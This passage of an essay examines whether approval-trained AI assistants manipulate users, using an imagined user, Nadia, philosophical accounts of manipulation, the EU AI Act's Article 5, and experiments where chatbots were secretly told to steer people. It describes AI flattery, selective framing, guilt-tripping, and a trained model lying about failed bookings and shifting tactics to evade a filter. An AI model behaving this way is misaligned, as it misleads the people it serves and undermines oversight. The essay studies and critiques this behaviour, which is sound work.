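The other common idea is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Influence that works through emotion does not necessarily do this. Jongepier and Klenk note that emotions can be rational responses, such as anger at an injustice. Carroll and colleagues mention a proposed definition of manipulation so broad that it might count a story as harmful because it plays on the reader's emotions.

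Noggle's 1996 account avoids this problem. On this account, beliefs should ideally be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the influencer's own version of these ideals for that person. If a friend sincerely but wrongly thinks that Nadia's sister is spiteful, and makes Nadia angry about it, the friend has made a mistake but hasn't manipulated her. Iago does manipulate Othello, because he makes him jealous while knowing that Desdemona is faithful.

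We can use these ideas to examine three things an assistant might do. In each case, we can ask whether the reply gives Nadia information relevant to what she should think or do, or whether it would have influenced her just as much if the facts had been different.

**Flattery.** Suppose the assistant tells Nadia that she has been remarkably patient. The same praise from a cousin who had watched the quarrel would be some evidence about her conduct. But the assistant has only Nadia's description, and might praise her sister's patience just as warmly if her sister were the user. Its praise therefore tells Nadia very little, but makes the conversation pleasant and the next piece of advice easier to accept, so it mostly bypasses her reasoning. Praise for an apology she has drafted is different, because the assistant can read the draft. If that praise is accurate, it gives her a reason to send the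 apology.

**Selective framing** gives a user some reasons and leaves out others, so it misdirects her reasoning without bypassing it. Suppose Nadia has told an assistant that her sister forgot her birthday and that her sister once drove her to hospital in the middle of the night. The assistant keeps returning to the birthday and never mentions the hospital. Everything it writes is true and relevant, and Nadia may reason sensibly from it to a conclusion that the full set of facts wouldn't support.

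Moti Gorin makes the same point with a case of manipulation between people. A politician who doesn't care about the environment wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting it, because she knows they care about it. Gorin thinks she has manipulated them even though she engaged their reasoning. One could reply that the voters are right about the environment but wrong about her. Nadia may likewise be right about the birthday but wrong about how the assistant chose what to mention. Every answer an assistant gives has to leave something out, so omission alone can't be the problem. It matters whether the assistant dwells on the birthday because it bears on what Nadia should do or because users like to hear about other people's faults.

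**Emotional appeals.** If the assistant points out to Nadia that her mother is ill and would love to see them reconciled, Nadia may feel sad. Her sadness fits the facts, and the facts bear on her decision, so the appeal gives her a reason. But if she says goodnight and the assistant replies that it will miss her, it plays on her concern for others and gives her no reason to stay, unless it really can miss people. A filter that checks only for emotional language would treat both replies the same way.

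Noggle's account works well for these cases, but like other trickery accounts it has difficulty explaining how pressure can be manipulative, since giving in to someone who will otherwise sulk all weekend can be sensible. This problem matters less for Nadia's assistant, which can do little to put that kind of pressure on her.

### Telling users about the influence

If the trouble with an influence is that people don't know about it, telling them should help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 488 people in the United States. Participants rated how true statements were, from 0 to 100, and then asked a chatbot for advice on a subject related to one they had doubted. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer people towards something harmful, such as high-risk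 decisions for someone who asked about managing money. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority. Each participant sent it seven to ten messages.

A randomly chosen group of 238 saw the conversation through an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without warnings.

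Without DISARM, people's ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people who used it. The difference is about 12 points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 16). DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, though their willingness to act on its advice fell less.

This is good evidence that disclosure can remove most of an influence, at least for beliefs and over a single conversation. It also suggests that much manipulation works because it is hidden, as the hidden-influence account claims, even if that account is wrong to require hiddenness in every case. However, people who saw the warnings still went along with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more often also tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim,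 although this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's bias sometimes backfired, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

The experiment doesn't show why the warnings worked. DISARM may have helped people recognise particular tactics, or it may have made them discount whatever the chatbot wrote, in which case they would also ignore good advice. It combined a general warning with tags, explanations and a summary, and Smith and colleagues didn't test these separately or try DISARM on an honest chatbot. In interviews about an early version, one participant described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how" and found that the tags made this clearer, which suggests the details helped at least some people.

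A bigger difficulty for Nadia is that DISARM copied its labels from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot had to plan which tactic to use, if any, and which aim it would serve. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but the two who labelled 100 replies agreed with each other only moderately. A language model given the same task agreed with each of them barely more often than chance would predict. An assistant trained on approval doesn't need a plan to win Nadia over, so there may be nothing to copy. Someone would have to decide from the words alone whether "anyone would be hurt" is a tactic or ordinary kindness, and often it could be either.

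The company could instead tell users that it trains the assistant on their approval. This would be true and worth saying, but Nadia would probably rarely think about it while using the assistant, just as she rarely thinks about why supermarkets put sweets by the till. A note that the assistant had taken her side in 28 of their last 30 conversations would be harder to forget.

### What the accounts imply about Nadia

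On the strict hidden-influence account, the assistant did not manipulate Nadia, because nobody intended to hide anything from her. If we drop the requirement of intention, whether it manipulated her depends on why she thinks it agrees with her. If she takes its agreement for an impartial judgement of the quarrel, she is mistaken about the reason for it, and its influence on her is hidden. If she knows that it would agree with her sister too, and enjoys the sympathy anyway, she has much weaker grounds for complaint on this account.

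Those who think manipulation can be open might still find that the assistant manipulated Nadia, even if it hid nothing. By Ashton and Franklin's standard, the question is whether she permitted the change. She chose to use the app, but she can hardly have agreed to want reassurance more than advice when nobody had told her this might happen. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, adds that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Nadia, who is content, might be an example. Even if the assistant manipulated her, we would need further evidence to show that she had lost control over her own life.

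Noggle's account is hard to apply because it isn't clear that the assistant has any ideals for Nadia. A rough substitute would be to give the same assistant a neutral description of the quarrel that doesn't reveal which sister is asking. If it then finds fault on both sides but tells Nadia that she did nothing wrong, it is leading her away from the answer it gives when there is nobody to please. If it sides with Nadia both times, it may be right or wrong, but there is less reason to suspect manipulation. The test covers only what Nadia believes about the quarrel. Her new desire also falls short if she still has good reason to want advice, which she might not if her sister will never budge.

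Klenk rejects the hidden-influence view and argues that manipulation is careless influence. As Jongepier and Klenk explain the idea, a manipulator chooses a method because it gets people to do what he wants, without caring whether it helps them see what reasons they have. This definition covers open guilt trips and sulking as well as lies. It also describes training on approval well, since a reply can earn approval without helping users understand their situation.

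The account may be too broad, since it also seems to cover a comedian, who chooses jokes for their effect and owes the audience no balanced view of the subject. Jongepier and Klenk ask whether careless influence counts as manipulation when nobody has a duty of care. Someone who gives advice about a family quarrel plausibly has that duty. An advice columnist who always took the letter-writer's side because those columns sold more papers would be careless even if she had never noticed the pattern. In the case of Nadia's assistant, the company that chose to train it on approval is the obvious candidate for carelessness.

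## Whether a system that does not know its effects can manipulate

A company can be careless about a product that manipulates nobody, so blaming the company for how it trained the assistant doesn't settle whether the assistant manipulated Nadia. Under most accounts, it would not count as a manipulator. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, points out that the best-known definitions, including those of Noggle, Marcia Baron, and Susser and colleagues, all require some intention or attitude in the manipulator. A system trained on user feedback may not have either.

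There is a good reason for the requirement. Graff imagines that Alice spends an evening looking at photos of her friends at parties and grows unhappy with her own quiet life. Her friend Brandon happens to message her then about a concert, and she says yes because she feels insecure. Brandon hasn't manipulated her, since he had no idea what state she was in. Suppose she instead sees an advertisement for the concert, because the site's algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing party photos. Alice buys a ticket for the same bad reason, and again no person planned it, yet many people would object to the advertisement and not to Brandon's message.

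### Three ways of not knowing

A system can be ignorant of its effects because nothing inside it represents them. One example is the simple program from the ten-evening calculation, which tried candour and reassurance on Nadia and kept whichever scored higher. It stores replies and totals, but has no entry for what Nadia wants.

The system might also represent the effect but be unable to report it. Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game developed an internal model of the position on the board. They also cite disputed evidence that language models represent the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text. An assistant might similarly contain an estimate of how much Nadia's taste for reassurance has grown and choose replies accordingly, yet answer "no" if she asked whether it was changing her. This would be hard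 to detect. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may use different concepts from ours, so that its planning doesn't look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even when it has that effect.

Finally, the company may know about the effect when the system does not. Suppose that in May an analyst compares thousands of users who talk to the assistant about family quarrels. She finds that after three months they ask for advice half as often as similar users who had a less agreeable version. She hasn't read anything Nadia wrote, and the assistant that answers Nadia that evening is the same one that answered her the evening before. If anything about the case has changed, it is what the company knows.

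### Harm to autonomy without a manipulator

One response is to stop looking for a manipulator. Graff considers three places where the missing intention might be and finds problems with each.

The intention might belong to the company as a whole. But philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions of their own, and a company controls its public statements so tightly that they are poor evidence of what it intends. The philosophers Nys and Engelen think Google showed a manipulative intention when it advised app developers to consider several ways of making money in order to maximise their revenue. Graff replies that this advice shows only that Google wants revenue, not what kind of influence it means to use to get it.

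The intention might belong to someone who works at the company, but a harm can be foreseeable to an organisation as a whole even though none of its members could reasonably have foreseen it. One engineer chooses the reward, another decides how long to train, and a manager approves the release because the ratings went up. Each of them can honestly deny having intended anything to happen to Nadia. The remaining candidate is the algorithm, and Graff thinks that people who want to restrain these companies shouldn't base their case on something as disputed as the mental states of software.

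He proposes to judge the influence by the risk it creates. On his "autonomy risk view", it is wrong to influence someone online if doing so predictably risks undermining a person's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to negligence. A housing company that exposes its tenants to asbestos wrongs them whether or not any of them falls ill, and regardless of whether it wanted them to. The comparison helps in Nadia's case because it may be impossible to prove that the assistant caused the change in her.

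Graff's account of autonomy requires that a person be able to act for good reasons and that her decisions fit her longer-term commitments. The assistant threatens Nadia's ability to act for good reasons when it presents "anyone would be hurt" as a finding about her quarrel, although it would probably have written the same to her sister. Graff illustrates the second requirement with Alice, who has decided to learn French and so has a new reason to study on a free evening. One evening at a club makes little difference, but if she regularly drops French for whatever appeals to her at the time, she has less control over her life. She can give up French and remain autonomous, provided she does so knowingly.

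Suppose that in January Nadia decided to patch things up with her sister. If by April she has considered this aim and given it up, Graff's condition is met. If she has merely stopped acting on it, one evening at a time, the condition isn't met, even if she says she is content. The condition helps with a user who has no view about her own desires, because it depends on what happened to a project she once had, not on what she now wants to want.

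Nys and Engelen object that views of this kind assume people would have acted autonomously without the influence, when shop music, tiredness and bad moods affect everyone's choices all the time. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that the influence only has to leave people substantially worse off than ordinary life does. He thinks social media meets this standard because its algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that shop music can't. The same is plausible of an assistant that reads everything Nadia writes, but this is an empirical claim, and Graff says his examples are meant to illustrate the harm, not to prove that it occurs.

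People who hold that machines can't manipulate could accept this view, but Graff stays neutral on whether to call such influence manipulation. He aims to say what is wrong with it. His asbestos comparison, though, leaves out why the assistant may be reassuring. Asbestos is in the walls because it resists fire, and it would be there even if it were harmless to lungs, whereas the assistant may be reassuring because reassurance changes people like Nadia. That seems to be a large part of what bothers people about the case, and a theory of negligence has no special place for it.

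### "Manipulative Machines"

In "Manipulative Machines" (2022), Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson argue that machines can manipulate people without anyone intending it. According to Cardiff University's summary of their argument, they keep the familiar idea that manipulation tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, but add that this tendency must partly explain why the behaviour occurs.

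The added condition separates the assistant from the stranger at dinner who made Daniel want to get drunk. The stranger's face doesn't look the way it does because of its effect on Daniel, so it isn't manipulative. Likewise, Brandon would have sent his message whatever mood Alice was in. But the hypothetical Instagram algorithm serves extremist videos partly because they keep people watching more than they would rationally choose to, so it counts as manipulating its viewers.

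Whether Nadia's case meets the condition depends on why the assistant reassures her, and "because users approve" is only part of the answer. In the ten-evening calculation, reassurance wins only because each instance makes the next more welcome. The effect on Nadia therefore explains the behaviour, and if that effect also bypasses her reasoning, the assistant meets both conditions. But if most users simply liked reassurance from the start, training would favour it for that reason, and any change in Nadia would be a by-product. The company would see the same high ratings in either case.

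The condition allows for influence on relevantly similar people, so the explanation doesn't have to involve Nadia herself. It is enough that reassurance worked on people like her, which fits the way companies pool feedback. The condition may even cover behaviour that a model picked up by imitation. A guilt trip copied from a fundraising letter has not yet worked on any of the model's users, but it was probably in the letter because guilt trips work on readers. If that counts as part of the explanation for the model's behaviour, the model has picked up a manipulative technique.

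Graff thinks that Pepp and colleagues are moving in the right direction but that their condition is often impossible to check, because nobody can say why a large neural network produced a particular output. He doesn't want a company to escape blame because its algorithm is hard to explain. This worry is fair for single replies but less serious for general tendencies, because a company can train two versions that differ only in the suspected cause. Han and colleagues used this method to trace the chatbot's many goodbyes to the hearts, without looking inside the network. A similar comparison could show whether reassurance increases only when users have time to get used to it.

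Another problem is that the two conditions together seem too broad. A baby's cry moves its parents without offering them any argument, and babies presumably cry as they do because crying has this effect. Yet few people would accuse a newborn of manipulation. Pepp and colleagues can answer that they present their condition as necessary but not sufficient, so a further condition could rule out the baby. Or they could accept the result and say that "manipulate" need not imply blame. The second answer suits machines quite well. According to the Cardiff summary, the algorithm is the manipulator, and companies are responsible for taking appropriate precautions before they release such systems. This is roughly how the law treats dog bites, for which the owner pays damages.

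The chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* goes further and holds that a person can be manipulated without anyone behaving manipulatively. On this view, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way, and technology can make that injustice possible. Nadia might then have been manipulated even if there is no manipulator. But applying this view to her case requires identifying the injustice. If the injustice is that the company changed what she wanted without her permission, the theory relies on a judgement about permission that people could dispute for the same reasons as before.

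### Recklessness and carelessness

A less radical way to extend the word is to require that a manipulator have a mind, but not that he intend to manipulate. An uncle who wants the whole family at his house for Christmas might say whatever gets them there without ever thinking of himself as manipulating anybody. As Carroll and colleagues summarise Baron's view, he would still be manipulative, because a manipulator needs only to intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how he achieves it.

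Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, a failure to hit the mean. The manipulative person steers others too much, at the wrong moments, or towards the wrong ends. The opposite vice, which she calls isolationism, is influencing people too little. An assistant that refused to express any opinion about Nadia's quarrel would avoid manipulating her, but it would be useless when she badly needed someone to tell her to ring her sister.

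Klenk's view that manipulation is careless influence also doesn't require an intention to manipulate, but it does require indifference to whether the method helps someone see their reasons. Neither recklessness nor carelessness fits the assistant comfortably. Recklessness means taking a known risk, and a program with no representation of its effects isn't aware of any risk. Carelessness seems to require something that could have taken care, so a washing machine that shrinks a jumper isn't careless. One could redefine carelessness without the attitude, so that an influence is careless whenever the process that selected it took no account of the person's reasons. The assistant might well fit that definition, but the account would then be much closer to that of Pepp and colleagues than to Baron's.

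Both views fit the company better than the system. The company has an aim, since it wants people to approve of the assistant and keep using it. Whether it was reckless depends on what it knew. A company that trained a chatbot on ratings before anyone had described the danger could say it didn't know, but that has been much harder to believe since OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o rollback.

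Graff's doubts about company intentions apply here too, because recklessness is also a state of mind, but it is easier to document than a wish to manipulate. One can find out whether a company was warned, whether it ran a test, and who decided to go ahead. People can disagree about whether OpenAI was reckless to release that update despite its expert testers' doubts, but they can base their arguments on the company's own account without guessing at anyone's hidden motives.

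### Functional intent

Some computer scientists think we can speak of a system's intentions without settling whether it has a mind. Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. They include intent because a definition of manipulation without it would also cover accidents. A system that is still trying out replies at random might produce one that works covertly, does harm and is well rewarded, and never do so again. It would be odd to group that system with one that produces such replies regularly.

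There are several proposals for making the idea precise. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner define it roughly as follows. A system intends an action if it

1. performed the action,
2. could have done something else, and
3. had no better option, judging by its own model of the world and its own measure of value.

On this definition, the assistant's reassuring replies could easily count as intended, because it gave them, it could have been candid instead, and reassurance earns more approval over ten evenings. (The third condition assumes that the system has a model of the world, and a list of replies and totals barely counts as one.) But the conditions apply only to the action, so they show that the assistant intended to reassure Nadia, which no one doubted, and leave open whether it intended to change her.

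Ashton's most basic definition concerns results, so it comes closer to what we need. A system intends a result if

1. it had alternatives,
2. it can observe when the result occurs,
3. it foresees that its action will cause the result, and
4. the result benefits it.

If the result is "Nadia gives a thumbs-up", a typical assistant may meet all four conditions. If the result is "Nadia wants more reassurance than she did in January", the conditions about alternatives and benefit still hold, at least in the calculation, and the assistant may be able to observe the change from her messages. Whether it meets all four then depends on whether it foresees the change. The simple program can't, because it represents nothing about her. A system that represents its effect on her might, even if it would deny this when asked. Ashton's definition therefore separates the two kinds of system sensibly, but applying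 it requires knowing what the system represents, which usually nobody can see. Researchers hope that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, will eventually help.

Kenton and colleagues offer a test that relies less on inspecting a system's internals. They define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest using this definition to measure intent. If a system adjusts its behaviour to maintain or increase its influence on someone, the influence looks intentional.

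To apply this test to the ten evenings, suppose instead that people came to like candour more with exposure, while their liking for reassurance stayed the same. Candid replies would earn 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on the first three evenings and 0.9 on each of the other seven, for a total of 8.4. Reassurance would earn 0.5 every evening, for a total of 5.0. The same training would now produce a candid assistant. The training favours whichever kind of reply grows on people, which is what the test looks for.

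The model that Nadia talks to in April, however, is fixed until the next update. If her tastes suddenly reversed, it might go on reassuring her regardless. In that case, the adapting system is the whole process of collecting ratings and retraining, which includes the company's staff. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, both the process and the model adapted. When a filter removed the lies about failed bookings, retraining produced a new tactic. The trained model also treated gullible users differently from others without any retraining. That is some evidence of intent in the model itself, although a model could recognise who will reward bad advice without foreseeing that the advice will change them.

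This notion of intent is useful because it predicts what will happen when someone tries to fix the problem. If an assistant says "anyone would be hurt" by accident, deleting the phrase solves the problem. If its training adapts to preserve the influence, the assistant will say "nobody could blame you" instead. Someone might object that this is intent in name only, since a thermostat adapts when you open a window and a virus adapts when you develop a vaccine, and we don't hold either responsible. But Carroll and colleagues aren't trying to hold the system responsible, and they say explicitly that designers remain answerable for its safety. The main weakness is practical, because researchers don't agree on how to measure this kind of intent or how much of it would be enough, so a rule that depended on it would be hard to enforce today.

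### The company that finds out

Another answer is that the company becomes the manipulator once it learns what effect the assistant has and decides to keep that effect. Suppose someone mistakenly sets a café's new till to charge for a large coffee unless the customer asks for a small one. Some customers pay for more coffee than they wanted, but nobody has manipulated them. Then the owner notices that takings are up, works out why, and leaves the till alone. From then on the setting is his pricing policy, and he can't excuse it by saying that someone else set the till.

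After the analyst's report in May, the assistant's maker is in the café owner's position. Before the report, high ratings could have meant that the assistant was helping people. Now the company knows that users like Nadia come to want less advice and more comfort, and it can choose whether to retrain the assistant. If it keeps the design because the ratings are good, the effect on users explains the assistant's behaviour through someone's decision, and that decision supplies the intention that was missing before.

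The company could reply that it knows about the effect but doesn't intend it, just as a dentist knows that the drill will hurt but doesn't drill in order to hurt anyone. It may keep the assistant warm because warmth helps lonely people, and regret that some of them come to rely on it. This could be true, and one way to check is to apply to the company the test that Kenton and colleagues devised for machines, and ask what it would do if the effect disappeared. A dentist who found a painless drill would buy it. Suppose the company learned that users no longer grew fond of reassurance, and that candour therefore earned more approval. If it would then switch to candour rather than keep the warm version for lonely users, the change in its users was how the design made money, not a side effect.

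If a company is responsible only for what it knows, its safest course is never to ask the analyst. Someone might also approve the next release without reading the analyst's report, so that no one person both knew and decided. Graff's standard handles these cases better because it covers a company that *should* have known. A company that stores millions of conversations and runs randomised comparisons every week is in a good position to find out, so it would be strange if declining to look made it less responsible.

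The accounts mostly disagree about what happened to Nadia between January and April, and come closer together once the company has the report:

| What manipulation or wrongdoing requires | January to April | After May, if the company keeps the design |
|---|---|---|
| An intention to manipulate | No manipulation | Manipulation if the company keeps the design for its effect on users |
| Behaviour explained by its tendency to bypass reasoning (Pepp and colleagues) | The assistant manipulates if this explains its reassurance | The same |
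| An aim pursued recklessly (Baron) | Depends on which warnings the company had | The company manipulates |
| Functional intent | Depends on whether the assistant, or its training, adapts to preserve the influence | The same |
| A predictable, avoidable risk to autonomy (Graff) | Wrong if the company should have known, whatever we call it | Wrong, whatever we call it |

Two of the rows don't change in May, because those accounts depend on facts about the assistant, not on what the company knows. This seems right for Nadia, since whatever happened to her happened before anyone wrote a report. It also means that these accounts need a separate theory of who should answer for what happened. The accounts based on the company's state of mind identify whom to blame, but they imply that two users with identical conversations, one in April and one in June, differ in whether somebody manipulated them.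 That is awkward for a criterion meant to protect users but normal for one meant to assign penalties, since the law often punishes the same injury differently depending on what the defendant knew.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Laws differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. Carroll and colleagues note that the United States requires intent for market manipulation, while the United Kingdom does not. Most American law on deceptive trading doesn't formally require intent, but courts treat proof of it as important evidence. There is little precedent on what intent means for an algorithm.

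The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour (Article 5(1)(a)). The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and if that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause somebody significant harm.

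The word "purposefully" seems to require a purpose, but "or the effect" seems to make one unnecessary. The drafting history partly explains this conflict. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, the Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques and covered only systems meant to change behaviour. The European Parliament's amendments widened the list of techniques and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without being meant to.

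A strict reader could reconcile the phrases by requiring the technique to be purposeful but not the distortion. Suppose a company builds an assistant that makes people feel guilty for cancelling their subscriptions, and one user becomes so attached to it that she gives up her job. The ban could apply even though the company never wanted her to resign, because it chose the guilt trips on purpose. On this reading, Nadia's assistant would probably fall outside the ban, since nobody chose a manipulative technique.

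The European Commission reads the phrase more broadly. In its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, purposefully manipulative techniques include those that "objectively aim" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, even if neither the company nor the system intends harm. The Commission states that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". For example, a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, or through reinforcement learning.

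It is odd to say that a technique objectively aims at something when no one aims it, and the Commission doesn't explain the idea in philosophical terms. The idea resembles functional intent, or the condition in "Manipulative Machines" that the influence must explain the behaviour. While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) recommended a similar approach in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They would identify purposefully manipulative techniques by asking whether the system had an incentive to change people, whether it acted as if it were planning to, and how unaware people were of this. They thought this would separate a systematic pattern from chance.

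As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the Commission also reads the ban as not applying if the manipulation is merely incidental and the company took appropriate measures to prevent and reduce it. A single sulky reply would probably be incidental. A pattern that training has reinforced for months would be hard to call incidental, and a company that never tested for it would struggle to show that it had taken preventive measures. So under the guidelines, a breach is possible with any of the three kinds of ignorance, and a company can't defend itself simply by showing that its model represents nothing about its users.

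The legal position has become firmer since the Commission first presented this reading, but it isn't final. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), dated 4 February, two days after the bans began to apply, describes the text as a draft that would take effect only on formal adoption. The catalogue entry for the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the date 29 July. National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. None of these steps changed the words "purposefully" or "effect". The guidelines aren't binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), because only the Court of Justice of the European Union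 can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could still argue for the stricter reading there and quote the Commission's own remark that the scope of these bans "should be interpreted narrowly". The maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, would give it reason to try.

### Nadia's case under Article 5

If Nadia lived in the European Union and complained to a national authority, the company's lack of intent would probably not be her biggest obstacle. She could argue that constant agreement is a manipulative technique, or even a subliminal one, even though she read the messages in full. The Commission describes subliminal techniques as capable of influencing people who remain unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on how they form values and opinions. Slow drift towards reassurance could fit the last part of that description,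 but the Commission's examples are mostly of things like images shown too briefly to notice.

Nadia would next have to show that the assistant distorted her behaviour, not only her preferences. Franklin and colleagues criticised this requirement in the draft because a system could distort someone's preferences at one time and change her behaviour only much later, and a law about behaviour might miss the connection. They recommended that the ban mention preferences explicitly, but the final text of Article 5(1)(a) still mentions only behaviour. Nadia can at least point to her decisions not to ring her sister on ninety evenings. Without the assistant, she would have rung on some of them.

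The requirement of significant harm is the hardest to meet. Psychological harm counts, and the Future of Privacy Forum says factors in its severity include cumulative effects, duration and reversibility, which helps someone whose loss built up slowly. She may have a case if she and her sister never speak again and this makes her ill, but she almost certainly has none if she feels fine, as contented Nadia does. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, proposed adding harm to people's time and autonomy to the Act's list. Contented Nadia could then complain that the assistant had taken something from her, even though she doesn't miss it.

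The Act's preamble lends the regretful Nadia some unexpected support. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 29* describes manipulative techniques as ones that can persuade people "to engage in unwanted behaviours", which is close to the volition test if "unwanted" means unwanted by the person herself. The Commission adds that the ban can apply even to someone who is aware of the influence, if she can't control or resist it. So knowing what the app was doing to her evenings wouldn't automatically defeat Nadia's complaint.

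If either Nadia complained, the authority would have to show that the assistant led her to decisions she would not otherwise have made. The best evidence would be a randomised comparison of users, which in most cases only the company can run.

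## What experiments and usage data show

The best evidence about Nadia's assistant would have to come from its maker. But other researchers have run experiments in which people talk to AI systems for a few minutes, and the AI company Anthropic has analysed conversations with its own assistant. Most of the experiments differ importantly from Nadia's case because the researchers told the system to steer people.

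Such instructions vary in how much they specify. A researcher can tell a model which tactics to use, such as making people feel guilty, or give it only an aim, such as getting people to buy a certain product, and let it choose the tactics. Nobody gave Nadia's assistant an aim, and whatever influence it had came from its training. An experiment with an instructed model can show how easily a conversation sways people, but not how often assistants sway people without being instructed to.

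### Hidden aims in short conversations

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions to discuss with an AI agent. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss pills. Others chose how to cope with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with friends. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the good option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the agent for more than ten turns.

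Each participant got one of three agents at random. The neutral agent tried to help. The second agent had a hidden aim to move the person towards a harmful option. The third had a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

| Agent | Moved to a harmful option (purchases) | Moved to a harmful option (emotional) | Moved to the best option (purchases) | Moved to the best option (emotional) |
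|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

(For harmful purchases, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden aim. The figures in the table are the ones that add up to 100% with the study's other results.)

Some people moved to a harmful option even with the neutral agent, so the effect of the hidden aim is the difference between the rows, about 30 percentage points for both kinds of decision. That is a large effect for a single conversation, although people may take less care over imaginary money than over their own. The exact size is uncertain because the 233 participants were split among six groups.

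The tactics made almost no difference, perhaps because a capable model with an aim comes up with its own tactics. This matters for assistants trained on approval because training might give them an aim that nobody wrote down. But in this experiment the researchers gave the agents their aims, so the result doesn't show that training does this.

In conversations about emotional problems, the agent that had tactics was mostly pleasant, like Nadia's assistant. Sabour and colleagues labelled 46% of its replies in these conversations as "pleasure induction" and only 5% as guilt trips. In conversations about purchases, 30% of its replies were pleasure induction. They also think the manipulative agents reinforced harmful inclinations people already had, because participants with emotional problems often stuck with a harmful option. However, this is poor evidence of reinforcement, because it happened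 more often with the neutral agent (38% of cases) than with the manipulative ones (25% and 27%).

Most participants probably didn't notice the influence. With emotional problems, 86% of those who had the hidden-aim agent found it helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral agent, and only 8% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives directly, so other participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention. The study therefore provides some evidence about whether the influence was covert, and more about whether it was harmful. But the researchers decided in advance which options were harmful, and someone who feels better after venting about her friends might disagree.

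Hidden influence can also be well meant. To build the PUPPET dataset, described in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In four of the experiment's six versions, the model had a hidden aim and was told to use manipulative tactics. In two of these the aim was harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the model, and in the other two it was meant to do good.

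Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For instance, someone who had told the model that she felt lonely rated a statement about whether AI can provide emotional or mental health support. Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction, but the median change was close to zero. Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people put a slider in the same place twice, so the 16-point average does not measure the effect of the hidden aims.

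### Process harm and outcome harm

The largest of these experiments is reported in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. It distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the harm of trying to get round someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt leads the person to believe or do something against their own interests. These correspond roughly to the criteria of bypassed reasoning and of harm.

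Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In the policy task, they rated their support from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five messages with the model, and rated it again. They could then sign a petition and donate some of their $3 bonus to a campaign group the researchers had invented. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden aim and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. They gave a second version a hidden aim but no such tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read cards with arguments for one side instead of talking to a model. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison shows how much effect a conversation has beyond that of one-sided written arguments.

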